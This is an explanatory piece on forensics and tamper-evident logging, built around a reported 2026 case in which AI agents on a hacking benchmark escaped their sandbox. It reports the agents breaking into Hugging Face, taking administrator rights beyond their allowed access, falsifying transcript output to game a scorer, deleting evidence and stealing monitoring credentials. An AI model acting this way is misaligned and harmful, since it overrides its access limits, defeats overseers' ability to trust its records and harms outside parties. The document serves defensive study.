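# Incident response and forensics when AI agents may have tampered with a laboratory's logs

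## What it means for a laboratory's own records to be suspect

When an intruder breaks into an organisation's computer systems, or someone with access misuses them, the organisation has to notice the problem, stop it and repair the damage. This work is called incident response, and the part that establishes what happened is called forensics. Both rely on logs, the records of events that a system writes automatically as it runs, such as who signed in, which program started and which machine contacted which other. Investigators usually arrive after the fact and have little other evidence.

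AI agents are a kind of suspect that older incident response practice did not consider. An agent is an AI model that runs commands and uses software tools over many steps to complete a task. Laboratories run many agents on their own machines to train them, to test them and to write code. If some of them escape the environment their operators set aside for them, the laboratory must reconstruct what they did from records that those agents may have been able to access. A record is suspect if the party under investigation could have changed it, even if nobody has shown that it did.

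In July 2026 OpenAI was testing two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. The agents running on those models were not supposed to have open internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, they gained it on 8 July through Artifactory, the server that supplied them with software packages. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they ran code on 41 production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents also took administrator control of Artifactory and, on 19 July, of a cluster in OpenAI's research infrastructure. An alert that day led OpenAI to the agents. OpenAI found the link with Hugging Face on 20 July and disclosed it the next day. Hugging Face had already announced the break-in on 16 July, and on 29 July it released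 a post-mortem that Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, judged more technical than OpenAI's report. OpenAI staff described the case at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) gave an outside view in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

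That outside view stops at 13 July, and its scope excluded the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The public therefore has to rely on OpenAI's account of what the agents did inside the company on 19 July. CrowdStrike, the security company OpenAI engaged to validate its key findings, may add support to that account, depending on how much weight readers give it.

### What a laboratory records, and who can change it

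The record closest to an agent is its transcript, which contains the text the model wrote before each action (its chain of thought), the commands it gave, and the output that came back. The software that runs the agent normally writes the transcript and keeps it outside the container, the closed-off environment where the agent's commands execute. Some of the July agents worked out that they could edit or delete the logs inside their own containers, and also concluded, correctly according to Wijk and colleagues, that those logs were not the authoritative copy. But the transcript can still contain false output, because that output comes from machines on which the agent has been working, and some of the July agents managed to falsify it.

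Each machine's operating system writes host logs, which record events such as programs starting and accounts being used. Anyone with root access, or unrestricted control of the machine, can edit those logs or stop the logging, so a host log is most useful when a copy has already been stored elsewhere. OpenAI reports that on 9 July two agents separately got root access to the virtual machine containing their test environment.

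Network logs are harder to alter because they come from gateways and firewalls that an agent's traffic passes through but the agent doesn't control. They can still mislead. The July agents reached the internet by getting Artifactory to make requests for them, so a firewall between Artifactory and the internet would record Artifactory as the sender.

Cloud providers keep audit logs that record which account made each administrative request, such as creating a machine or reading a stored password. A laboratory's own administrators normally cannot rewrite the provider's copy, but they can often switch off parts of the logging or delete the copies they have exported. An agent with stolen administrator rights can do the same. The 19 July alert came from unusual identity-related calls under roles that belonged to Artifactory, and such logs typically cover this kind of activity.

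Code history is kept in a version-control system, usually Git, which stores every change with a name, a date and a fingerprint computed from the change and everything before it. Anyone who rewrites an old entry alters all the later fingerprints, and a colleague with an earlier copy can see the mismatch. But the name on a change is only text that the committer supplies, unless the laboratory requires signatures, and an agent that works as a programmer adds to this record every day with full permission. The history is good evidence of the order of changes but weaker evidence of provenance, meaning who or what produced a piece of code, from which inputs and on which machine.

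Training records include the tasks, transcripts of the model's attempts, the scores, and copies of the model saved during training. Training software writes these records, commonly to shared storage where many researchers can change them. The records can mislead even when nobody has tampered with them. OpenAI describes a training task in which an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent found a way into the environment that held the original, copied it, and earned a positive score. That score accurately records what the grader accepted, but it doesn't show that the agent copied the library instead of recreating it.

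### The response cycle, and where it needs believable logs

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), known to practitioners as SP 800-61 Revision 3, sets out the current guidance of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The 2012 edition presented incident response as a cycle of four phases, when a separate team could usually finish the job in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, and the 2025 edition replaces the cycle with six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. The first three cover preparation. Respond includes both containing an intruder and removing what it left behind, and teams learn throughout the process instead of waiting until the end.

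The steps of incident response are to prepare, detect, contain, remove, recover and learn. In the table below, the middle column gives a central recommendation for each step, and the right-hand column gives an inference about what that recommendation requires of the logs.

| Step | Recommendation | What has to be true of the logs |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Generate logs and make them available for continuous monitoring | The systems that write them are sound |
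| Detect | Send logs constantly to a small number of log servers and correlate them | Entries were true when they left their source |
| Contain | Stop the incident from spreading, automatically or by hand | Very little: responders can cut off a machine without knowing its history |
| Remove | Identify every affected machine and service | The intruder left traces wherever it went |
| Recover | Check backups and restored systems for signs of compromise before use | Investigators learned the right signs to look for |
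| Learn | Review what happened and how well the response worked | The reconstruction is correct |

Containment, which for a laboratory means stopping the agents and cutting off their access, is the only step that bad records leave mostly unaffected. They hinder removal the most. Nelson and colleagues warn that a superficial search for other affected systems can let an incident continue indefinitely on targets nobody is watching, and even a long search is superficial if it is guided by edited logs.

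The guidance on evidence has a similar gap. Under it, responders should preserve the integrity and provenance of the data they collect and protect their own notes in the same way, but these precautions start only at collection. If an agent changed a log an hour earlier, careful handling preserves the false version.

Nelson and colleagues foresee some of this. They recommend monitoring the security tools themselves for signs of tampering, and they accept that an organisation may have to replace the hardware of every compromised system if a highly sophisticated intruder has not revealed the full scope of its tactics. They do not discuss an intruder that the organisation is running on purpose.

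### When the suspect is the laboratory's own agent

The closest case in the guidance is the malicious insider, about whom the team should notify human resources. Like an insider, an agent has legitimate access. OpenAI had issued its agents a shared credential (a password, token or key that proves identity to a system) for Artifactory. In May 2026, well before the break-in, agents used it to leave one another notes on the server, and OpenAI states that they exploited no vulnerability to do so. The usual definition of an incident, which Nelson and colleagues take from US federal law, covers both harm "without lawful authority" and breaches of policy. The notes fit better as a breach of policy. In a log they would have looked like permitted use, and because many workloads held the same credential, the credential alone could not show which agent had written which note.

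Unlike a human insider, an agent runs in many copies. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym in July. Wijk and colleagues count roughly 1,200 that found an improvised message board on Artifactory and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agent that started the board later gave its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a larger budget, which then directed hundreds of others. If responders had stopped only the first agent after that, the agents' project would have continued.

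Speed is another difference. By OpenAI's account, the agents went from running code in a single Hugging Face worker to having administrative access across several clusters in less than 13 hours. Forlini puts OpenAI's detection latency (the time between a compromise and its recognition by someone able to act) at about a week for the break-in.

The agent may also have worked on the monitoring software itself. OpenAI uses coding agents internally and is building tools on its own models to test the security of its research systems. If an agent wrote or modified the program that collects logs or raises alarms, a log that shows nothing unusual could mean that nothing unusual happened or that the agent made the program leave it out. OpenAI describes no such case. It does report that on 19 July agents read stored secrets that included sensor credentials for its security monitoring tool. It mentions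 no use of these credentials, but an investigator would have to ask what someone could do with them.

A single July transcript often ran to many millions of tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), far more than a person could read. Wijk and colleagues therefore gave much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They say they could not rule out that these agents had deceived them.

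### Four histories behind one gap

When responders find a stretch of a transcript missing, or a command whose output makes no sense, the most mundane explanation is an accident. Most of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues received lacked a little of the agent's activity, partly because containers had reset and lost recent records. But some agents also tried to trigger resets on purpose, because a reset would have wiped the record of their cheating. The investigators saw no sign that any had succeeded by 13 July. Responders would find it hard to tell from the gap alone whether an agent had caused a reset.

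An agent may instead have falsified the record to fool an automated grader. The July agents gave this motive in every case Wijk and colleagues saw where they explained why they altered their transcripts. The agents had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would check their transcripts for cheating. OpenAI was not using such a scorer, but investigators later read the transcripts.

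Deliberate tampering to deceive people is the explanation responders fear most, but the July transcripts contain little evidence of it. Wijk and colleagues found only rare, weak examples of agents reasoning about how to escape human notice. The strongest examples concerned outsiders. In one, an agent proposed a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and labelled it as temporary network diagnostics. They caution that their scans could have missed a few clearer cases.

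An outside intruder may also be using stolen credentials. A log entry with a valid credential is equally consistent with an insider and a thief. To Hugging Face, the July agents were outside intruders. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer to ask whether the attacker had touched its data, three days before it found evidence that the agents were its own.

To tell these histories apart, investigators need an independent source, meaning a record that the suspected agent could not have altered with the same access it used to alter another. Finding and comparing such sources takes time, but the response does not have to wait. Nelson and colleagues recommend declaring an incident based on the "known and assumed characteristics" of the activity, and they leave the search for whoever was responsible to the analysis that follows. Whichever history is true, the first steps are much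 the same. Responders stop the agents, cut off their access and copy the records before anything else changes them. They also mark out the suspect period, which runs from the earliest possible compromise to the moment someone verifies containment.

This policy can disrupt research. A laboratory whose containers reset from time to time will always have gaps in its records, and it cannot halt work for each one. A gap accompanied by signs of unauthorized access is a stronger reason to halt. In late June, OpenAI's responders traced an alert to an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff treated that explanation as a sufficient response and advised that the run did not need to stop.

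Motive matters later, when the laboratory decides where else to look and whether to keep using the model. The best evidence of motive is the chain of thought. There is some reason to believe it, because the July agents did not appear interested in falsifying theirs, even though a grader with the full transcript could have read it too. But the chain of thought is in the same transcripts whose other contents are in doubt.

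## What a log can and cannot prove after a compromise

A log entry has integrity if nobody has changed it since the system wrote it, but it may have been false when it was written. In one of the July transcripts, an agent gave a command that should have printed the word REAL and then paused. The transcript instead shows the output SPOOFTEST and no pause, because a hidden command had run in place of the visible one. Wijk and colleagues, who describe the case, report no sign that anyone edited the entry afterwards, so it has integrity but is false about which command ran.

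To check a log's integrity, investigators need the log and a small piece of information stored out of the intruder's reach. Cryptographers have known how to do this since the 1990s. Investigators also need an independent source to check whether the log's entries are true, and cryptography cannot replace it.

### Seven ways a record can fail

The table lists the main ways a record can go wrong, with examples that Wijk and colleagues give from July. The last column covers a tamper-evident log, which lets an investigator detect later changes but does not prevent them.

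| Failure | What happens | July 2026 | Does a tamper-evident log reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Someone removes an entry | Agents tried to delete messages from their board; investigators saw no attempt succeed | Yes, except perhaps for the newest entries |
| Alteration | Someone rewrites an entry | Agents edited logs inside their own containers | Yes, with the same exception |
| Insertion | Someone adds an entry for an event that never happened | An agent considered planting an invented transcript for the scorer to find | Yes, if the entry goes in among older ones |
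| Suppression at the source | The event happens and the system never writes it down | A hidden command ran and the transcript did not list it | No |
| False entry at the source | The system writes down something that did not happen | The transcript shows a command that never ran, with invented output | No |
| Wrong clock | The entry is right but its time is wrong or missing | Transcripts had no times for individual actions | It fixes the order, not the hour |
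| Flooding | A mass of entries buries the important ones or fills the storage | The board's part of Artifactory held about 20 million entries, of which about 1.2 million were messages or pieces of files | No |

A tamper-evident log reveals only some inserted entries. If an intruder inserts an invented entry between two old ones, the sequence breaks and a check will find the break. But an intruder who controls the machine can have it add the invented entry to the end of the log in the ordinary way, and no check will detect it.

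Even without forgery, clock errors can change who appears to have done something first. The July transcripts carried only approximate start and end times, so Wijk and colleagues estimated the time of each action. When they tested the estimates against about 139,000 known times, the median error was about 12 seconds and the worst was about nine hours. They had placed one apparent falsification before the message board existed, which would mean that an agent invented the technique before it had other agents to learn from. The investigators now think that the transcript was out of order, that their estimate was far off, or that the event was not a falsification.

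### Hash chains

A hash function turns any piece of data into a number of fixed length, the hash. The same data always gives the same hash. With a good function, such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs that give the same one. A system that keeps a hash chain stores each entry mᵢ together with a hash hᵢ, which it computes from that entry and the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ mᵢ)

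Here H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end.

A toy hash function shows how this works. It adds the new entry to the previous hash, squares the result and keeps the last three digits. Suppose a log records how many files an agent downloaded in each of four hours: 12, 43, 20 and 5. The chain starts from 0, so the first hash is 12 squared, or 144. For the second, 144 plus 43 is 187, and 187 squared is 34,969, so the hash is 969. Now suppose an intruder changes the 43 to a 3 to hide the busy second hour.

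| Hour | Original entry | Original hash | Entry after the change | Hash computed from the changed log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 144 | 12 | 144 |
| 2 | 43 | 969 | 3 | 609 |
| 3 | 20 | 121 | 20 | 641 |
| 4 | 5 | 876 | 5 | 316 |

If the intruder changes the entry but not the stored hashes, anyone who repeats the calculation gets 609 where the log has 969. A more careful intruder also replaces the last three hashes with the new ones. The log is then consistent again, and only someone who wrote down 876 before the break-in can detect the change.

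The last hash in the chain, called the head, depends on every entry before it, so a laboratory that keeps this one number safe can check a log of any length. The toy function is far too weak for real use, because replacing 43 with 669 would also give 969. The fingerprints in a Git history form a hash chain built on a real hash function.

### Protecting the entries written before a break-in

A plain hash chain uses no secret, so an intruder can rebuild it as easily as the system built it. Adding a message authentication code, a short tag that a machine computes from data and a secret key, stops only intruders who don't have the key. The machine that writes the log has to hold the key, so an intruder who takes over that machine gets the key too.

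Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, dealt with this by changing the key after every entry. The logging machine begins with a key k₀ that it shares with a trusted machine elsewhere. For each entry it then does the following:

1. It computes the chain hash hᵢ.
2. It computes a tag from hᵢ with the current key kᵢ, and stores the tag with the entry.
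3. It computes the next key, kᵢ₊₁ = H(kᵢ), and overwrites kᵢ so that no copy remains.

Anyone who has the current key can hash it to get the next one, but cannot reverse the hash to get the previous one. Suppose an intruder takes over just after the machine has written entry t, and finds the log and the key kₜ₊₁. The intruder can then write entries from t+1 onwards that pass every check, but cannot compute the tags needed to forge earlier entries. The intruder can still delete earlier entries, but the trusted machine kept k₀, so it can compute every later key and will detect the gap when it next checks the log. If the intruder breaks in before the machine has erased kₜ, the intruder can also forge entry t.

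Cryptographers call this property forward security. In work they first wrote up in 1998, Bellare and Yee (2001) also applied forward-secure authentication to access logs on machines that someone may break into.

Schneier and Kelsey also encrypt each entry with a key that the machine derives from kᵢ and then destroys, so an intruder cannot read entries written before the break-in. An agent that reached a laboratory's security logs would then be unable to learn from them which of its earlier actions had attracted attention.

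The scheme depends on assumptions that a laboratory has to check. One is that the machine can destroy old keys. Operators of virtual machines often save snapshots, which are copies of a machine's state, and a snapshot that includes memory also includes the key in use at the time. An intruder who finds such a snapshot from Monday can forge every entry since then. Another assumption is that the storage will never fill up. Many logging systems overwrite their oldest entries when they run out of space, so an intruder could erase old evidence by causing enough new events.

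The trusted machine is also a weak point because it can compute every key. An agent that got into it could forge the log, and so could the machine itself. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) showed how to use public-key cryptography to give a checker a key that verifies entries but cannot create them. This suits a laboratory that wants an outsider to check its logs without being able to write them.

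Forward-secure logging does not protect entries written after the break-in. Schneier and Kelsey say that once an attacker controls the machine, it will write whatever the attacker wants. An investigator therefore needs a reliable date for the break-in to know which entries to rely on, because the log passes every check and does not show where the protection stopped.

### Checking a large log without reading it all

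To check one entry in a hash chain against a trusted head, an auditor has to recompute every hash from that entry to the end, which can mean close to a million hashes in a log of a million entries. A Merkle tree reduces the work. The system hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this with the results until a single hash, the root, is left.

For the four download counts, the system would hash the entries for hours 1 and 2 together, hash those for hours 3 and 4 together, and then hash the two results into the root. To check that the 43 is still in the log, an auditor who holds the root needs only two hashes from the log's operator: the hash of the first entry and the joint hash of the third and fourth. The auditor uses them to recompute the root and compares the result with the root already held. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so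 a log of 1,048,576 entries needs 20 hashes, which take up 640 bytes with SHA-256.

Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, built such a tree for a log whose operator nobody trusts. Whenever an auditor asks, the operator must prove that a particular event is still present and that the current log is consistent with the log the auditor saw before. An auditor who kept last week's root can therefore demand proof that nothing from last week has changed. Crosby and Wallach's implementation handled more than 1,750 events and 8,000 audits a second on 2009 hardware. Nordberg (2014) notes in *Auditable logs?* that trees of this kind are used in Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates with which websites prove their identity.

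Crosby and Wallach do not assume that anyone knows when the logger became untrustworthy, and a laboratory starting an investigation does not know this either. But they do assume that the clients, the programs that send events to the log, are trustworthy. In a laboratory, the client may be the agent under suspicion or a machine that it controls. The tree will then protect the client's false reports from alteration as securely as it protects accurate ones.

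Someone also has to audit the log. If a laboratory builds the tree but never asks for a proof, it will not notice a change until someone investigates an incident.

### Truncation and deposits outside the system

The easiest way to defeat a hash chain is to cut off the end of the log. If an intruder removes the last two of the four download entries, 12 with hash 144 and 43 with hash 969 remain, and both hashes still verify. Keys that change as the log grows make this harder but don't prevent it. An intruder who took over after entry t cannot delete the last ten entries and keep writing, because the keys would no longer match the sequence, but can delete them and stop writing, so that the machine seems to have crashed ten entries earlier.

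Schneier and Kelsey make it harder for an intruder to hide deletions from a log. The logging machine registers each new log with the trusted machine at the start, so that a whole log cannot disappear unnoticed. When it finishes a log, it writes a closing entry and destroys the last key, so that a later intruder cannot forge an earlier closing entry. A missing closing entry is therefore a warning, but a weak one in a laboratory, where machines often crash and restart without any intruder.

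The better remedy is to store the head somewhere else at regular intervals. If the log grows by r entries a second and the laboratory deposits a head every Δ seconds, an intruder can delete at most r × Δ of the entries from before the break-in without detection. At 100 entries a second, hourly deposits leave up to 360,000 entries exposed, and a deposit every minute leaves up to 6,000. Depositing a 32-byte head every minute takes only about 46 kilobytes of storage a day. The intruder could also rewrite the exposed entries if the log uses a plain hash chain, but not if it uses changing keys.

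Schneier and Kelsey would have the designer choose how often a machine sends out its log entries according to how often a break-in seems likely. If the designer expects one every minute, the machine should send its entries out at least once or twice a minute. They were thinking of devices such as electronic wallets, which might go a long time between contacts with a bank. A laboratory's machines are nearly always on a network and can send out every entry as they write it, and Schneier and Kelsey accept that a constant, reliable link makes their method unnecessary. A laboratory that tests hacking agents should clearly send out entries almost as soon as it writes them, since daily deposits could have missed the July agents' whole advance through Hugging Face's clusters.

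A laboratory that copies its entries to a central server still has a use for deposits. The copies preserve the content, and the deposits show whether someone has since changed the copies. Deposits alone cannot restore missing entries, so an investigator might learn that roughly 6,000 entries are gone and when the gap began, but not what they contained. Schneier and Kelsey point out that no cryptographic method can prevent deletion, and that preventing it requires paper or hardware that can write but not erase. They give the example of Cliff Stoll, who attached a printer to a network computer to keep a record while he pursued an intruder through a research laboratory's computers in the 1980s.

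Deposits also help date entries when clocks are wrong. If an outside party received one head at 10:00 and the next at 10:05, the entries between them were added to the log in those five minutes, whatever their timestamps.

The head must be stored where an intruder's stolen credentials cannot reach it. OpenAI reports that on 19 July agents obtained tokens for its cloud identity and access management service. Storing the head in another folder of the same cloud account would give little protection against someone with such tokens. It would be safer to store it with a different company, on a write-once disc or on paper. A head is also short enough to dictate. Schneier and Kelsey describe a version of their start-up procedure that requires giving about 22 digits over the telephone. They also suggest that machines record one another's heads, so that an intruder who alters one log has to alter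 the others to match. This would require few resources across thousands of research machines, but it works only if the intruder fails to reach at least one machine that holds a copy.

### The falsified transcripts of July 2026

The July agents had two aims in tampering with their transcripts, one affecting the truth of the log and the other its integrity. Each ExploitGym task requires a flag, a piece of data meant to prove that the agent has broken into its target. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to calculate flags without breaking into anything. They expected a scorer to check their transcripts, so each wanted to stage a break-in that had not happened, which required false entries at the source. An agent that had already calculated its flag considered itself "poisoned" and also wanted to erase the record of seeing it, which required deleting or altering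 an old entry.

The agents learned to make false entries. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (roughly 7%) that the recorded output was not the genuine output of the recorded command. At least 30 transcripts contained such output by the end of 9 July, when agents could add invented text to genuine output but could not remove the genuine part. From 11 July they could replace the genuine output completely. Every case the investigators found was a small test and easy to recognise.

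Their count is probably too low. The automated search that produced it missed at least one agent that had certainly falsified output, and an earlier, broader search for deception missed the practice entirely. Many more agents were interested in tampering than succeeded at it. At least 20% clearly expressed interest, and looser definitions, which included some other ways of tampering with the scorer, gave figures near 50%.

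Wijk and colleagues found no transcript that an agent had changed after the fact. Agents edited the logs inside their containers, but those edits did not affect the transcripts. The investigators do not rule out that they missed a successful change. They add that the agents' later access to OpenAI's infrastructure, between 13 and 19 July, could have given the agents new ways to alter transcripts.

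If OpenAI had kept every transcript as a hash chain with changing keys and deposited the chain heads with another company every minute, investigators could have ruled out later edits to nearly everything the agents did before they gained that access. But the falsified outputs would have remained in the transcripts. The logging software would have hashed and tagged SPOOFTEST as the next entry, and that entry would pass every check today. A note saying that the transcript's integrity is verified might even make a reader trust the false line more.

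The case also shows that log entries can be false before the logging machine is compromised. Schneier and Kelsey's guarantee covers entries written before an intruder takes over that machine. In July, as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, the mechanism that wrote the transcripts stayed sound, but the agents had gained control of the source of the output it recorded. An investigator therefore has to ask when each source of entries may have been compromised, as well as when the logger was.

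Before an agent could falsify output, it had to take preparatory steps, and those steps appear in its transcript. The agent also could not see any output that the transcript lacked. A transcript is therefore fairly good evidence up to the first preparatory step, but later outputs need support from other sources. The chain of thought often helped as well, because agents remarked on their successes. However, the preparatory steps are hard to recognise, and they were complicated enough that the automated searches sometimes failed to follow them.

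Some of the agents impersonated others on the message board, and on 13 July one agent devised a scheme for signing messages cryptographically. Wijk and colleagues believe it was mainly meant to let agents prove who they were when they told others to hold, go ahead or stop. Within two and a half hours, 19 identities had published keys, and by the end of the day they had signed a total of 429 messages. A valid signature shows that the holder of a key wrote a message and that nobody has changed it since. It does not show that the message is correct, and it does not firmly establish which agent holds the key, because the agents published their keys on the same board where the impersonation had taken place. Investigators can still use the signatures to group messages by key.

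### Two accounts of the same tampering

OpenAI also describes agents that tried to erase or tamper with their outputs and message logs. It reports that none of the attempts it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see", and that it found little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers. Wijk and colleagues, working from transcripts that OpenAI gave them, write that agents altered outputs in those transcripts, which on a plain reading conflicts with OpenAI's account.

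Graders are easy to protect from false output in a transcript, because they don't have to read transcripts. OpenAI's ExploitGym scorer, for example, did not read them. Monitors are harder to protect, because a monitor that looks for bad behaviour has to read some record of what the agent did.

The monitors may have read a different record, taken at a point the agents had not reached. OpenAI's statement would then be true in the strongest sense, and OpenAI would have a second copy to check all 1,300 transcripts against. OpenAI may instead be claiming only integrity, meaning that no agent changed the logs after the system wrote them. A monitor could then have read SPOOFTEST from a log that nobody had "affected". The two accounts may also cover different runs. OpenAI makes its statement while discussing how its models learned to cheat during training, although it mentions the flag, which belongs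 to hacking tests such as ExploitGym.

OpenAI probably knew about the falsified outputs. Wijk and colleagues discovered them during their last visit, on 15 and 16 August, and sent OpenAI a draft on 19 August. OpenAI returned comments the next day, and both reports came out on 26 August. The outside investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so they could not query its wording.

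The integrity reading seems the most likely. Wijk and colleagues guess that if OpenAI had used a scorer to check for cheating, the scorer would have read the same kind of transcript that they were given. A single comparison would test this guess. OpenAI could publish its monitoring system's record of the moment when the agent's command should have printed REAL. If that record shows SPOOFTEST instead of REAL, the logs were intact but false. If it shows the hidden command, OpenAI has an independent source and can test the other 95 transcripts the same way.

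By 19 July, agents had administrator rights on the cluster that ran the message board, so they could probably have deleted or edited messages before OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents materially altered the board, partly because the agents had little reason to, but they cannot rule it out. If OpenAI had deposited a root hash of Artifactory's storage with an outside party on 18 July, investigators could have checked whether every message from before that date was still there and unchanged, though they would still have had to work out which messages were true.

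## Detection latency and how far back the doubt reaches

Investigators usually date a break-in by working backwards from a later alert. In OpenAI's case, the alert that led investigators to the agents came on 19 July 2026. The earliest suspicious file OpenAI has confirmed dates from 20 April, 90 days earlier.

### Three intervals

Detection latency is the time from a compromise to the first signal, such as an alert, a crash or a complaint from outside, plus the time until someone able to act recognises what the signal means. It does not include containment, the further time responders need to stop the agents and cut off their access.

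Measuring the intervals separately helps because each has its own remedy. More sensors can shorten the time to a signal, but they won't shorten the time to recognition if the staff who read the alerts explain them away. The time to containment depends mostly on whether anyone can switch off a whole class of runs at once.

### Nine days as administrator

According to OpenAI's table of key events, agents gained administrator rights at 20:15 UTC on 26 June by exploiting a flaw in how Artifactory renews access tokens. Within 22 minutes they had created two administrator accounts of their own. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a machine tries many network ports to find out which services answer. OpenAI gives no hour for this alert and leaves it out of the table, but it came soon, at most 28 hours after the agents became administrators.

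Recognising the compromise took much longer. The responders who examined the alert worked out that an ExploitGym run was using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network, but they let the run continue. On 29 June the agents ran their first confirmed command through a plugin they had installed in Artifactory. Late on 4 July they overloaded the server and it became unavailable. While restoring it, responders found the unauthorised accounts and plugins, and they opened a security incident at 19:50 on 5 July, 8 days, 23 hours and 35 minutes after the agents had gained administrator rights. Agents that used the server more lightly would probably have kept their access for longer, because it was the outage that led to the discovery.

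The on-call staff's response is partly understandable, because ExploitGym asks agents to hack, and a port sweep from a hacking test can look like the test working as intended. But OpenAI says that on 5 and 6 July the leaders responsible for incident response were still unaware of the message board and of what the communication between agents meant, although responders had known about the board for eight days. Another internal team had seen an agent using one, along with forbidden internet access, around 26 May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* counts both episodes among the warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. Detection latency should be measured to the point when someone with the authority to halt the run learns of the problem, which may be weeks after an engineer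 first sees it.

### From the stolen key to the stop

OpenAI brought a rebuilt Artifactory into service at 01:16 on 6 July. Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July, less than 47 hours later, and at 08:46 on 13 July they stole the key that the server uses to sign its administrator tokens. The first alert after the theft came at 12:03 on 19 July, 6 days, 3 hours and 17 minutes later. By then Hugging Face, the victim of the agents' other break-in, had detected that intrusion without OpenAI's help. The Decoder reported that Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI when OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible.

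Responders began to stop the ExploitGym runs at 17:37 on 19 July, 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert. OpenAI gives no time at which its staff understood the alert, so outsiders cannot divide those hours between recognition and containment. Its table places these events within them:

- **14:43.** Agents stole tokens for the system that builds and tests software in the research environment. They also used cloud credentials to read 956 stored secrets.
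- **15:59.** They broke out of a container and got root access on the machine beneath it.
- **16:35.** They created a container with wide privileges and tried to attach a copy of a machine's disk to it. The attempt failed, but a second one succeeded shortly afterwards.
- **16:48.** An agent created a new administrator account on Artifactory.
- **16:50.** Inside the test environment, an agent replaced a helper session with one that it controlled.
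- **17:00.** An agent replaced the programs that accepted connections to its test target, including connections from other agents.
- **17:11.** Somebody deleted containers and storage volumes that agents had created, and cleaned up.
- **17:34.** An agent solved the task it had been set and captured the flag.

OpenAI doesn't say who made the deletion at 17:11. Its responders terminated six containers of this kind in the first hours of 20 July, but at 17:11 they had not yet begun to stop the runs, so an agent probably did it. Whatever the motive, some evidence about the previous hour disappeared 26 minutes before the response reached the agents.

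At 14:43, 2 hours and 40 minutes after the monitoring tool raised the alarm, the agents read the tool's sensor credentials. Sensor records made after this theft need more support from other sources than earlier records do.

### Where the suspect period begins

A laboratory should date the start of the suspect period from the earliest date on which a compromise was possible, rather than from the first alert or the earliest act that investigators have confirmed.

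The time of the alert is the worst choice for the start of the period in doubt. If OpenAI had trusted everything from before the alert at 12:03 on 19 July, it could have restored Artifactory from a copy made on 18 July and put back a server whose signing key the agents had held for five days.

The earliest confirmed act is a better starting point, but it tends to move earlier as people keep looking. OpenAI's narrative of the incident begins on 8 May, when an agent that could not open some linked documents tried to reach them through Artifactory and incidentally left a file there. Its table begins 18 days earlier, at 07:59 on 20 April, with the "earliest confirmed 2026 write activity in this Artifactory instance". Earlier writes may have gone unconfirmed or occurred in another instance, since OpenAI ran more than one. Several OpenAI researchers also told Wijk and colleagues that the models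 had tended to set up various kinds of improvised message boards since at least May.

Investigators find the earliest date an act could have happened by asking what it required and when those conditions were first met. Writing a file to Artifactory required only the shared credential that OpenAI had issued, so the period in doubt starts when capable agents first received that credential. Administrator access required a flaw in the token system, so the period could start when the agents could first reach a version with that flaw. Investigators can move the start later only if evidence from outside the suspect systems rules out the earlier dates. One example would be a backup that the agents could never access and that contains none of their accounts.

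The earlier the period of doubt starts, the more checking a laboratory has to do, because everything written or changed since then needs some sort of check. The laboratory can reduce this work by asking what the agents were able to alter at each stage, instead of doubting every record equally from the first day. In the table below, the dates are the first confirmed ones from OpenAI's account, and the right-hand column is an inference.

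| From (UTC) | What agents could do | What falls into doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April, 07:59 | Write files to Artifactory | Files that any user of the server could write |
| 26 May, 18:24 | Reach outside machines through Artifactory | Network records that name Artifactory as the sender |
| 26 June, 20:15 | Act as Artifactory's administrator | Its accounts, settings and software packages |
| 29 June, 04:55 | Run commands as the Artifactory service | Any log that the service could write |
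| 13 July, 08:46 | Run code in the rebuilt server and sign its administrator tokens | Its record of who acted as administrator |
| 19 July, 15:59 | Act as root on a machine beneath Artifactory | That machine's own logs |

The doubt extends beyond the logs to the models themselves. According to OpenAI, the research model behind most of the July attack had trained during the weeks when the message board and the route to the internet were open. Investigators therefore have to ask what a model learned during the suspect period, as well as what its agents altered.

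The end of the period in doubt can move too. By 6 July OpenAI had a rebuilt server, had withdrawn the shared credential from new workloads and had blocked the flaw it knew about. Three attempts to reach outside addresses failed that day, which must have looked like containment. The agents then found a different flaw. After the July attack, OpenAI reported by 23 July that it had shut down every workload of the model family involved, but six days later it shut down another saved copy that was still in light use. A laboratory should close the period only after checking that the access is gone, because the order to remove it may have missed something.

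### When the logs are younger than the compromise

Most organisations delete logs after a fixed time to save storage. Suppose a laboratory keeps them for 30 days and learns on 19 July of a compromise that began on 20 April, 90 days earlier. Its oldest surviving entries date from 19 June, so it has no logs from the first 60 days of the compromise.

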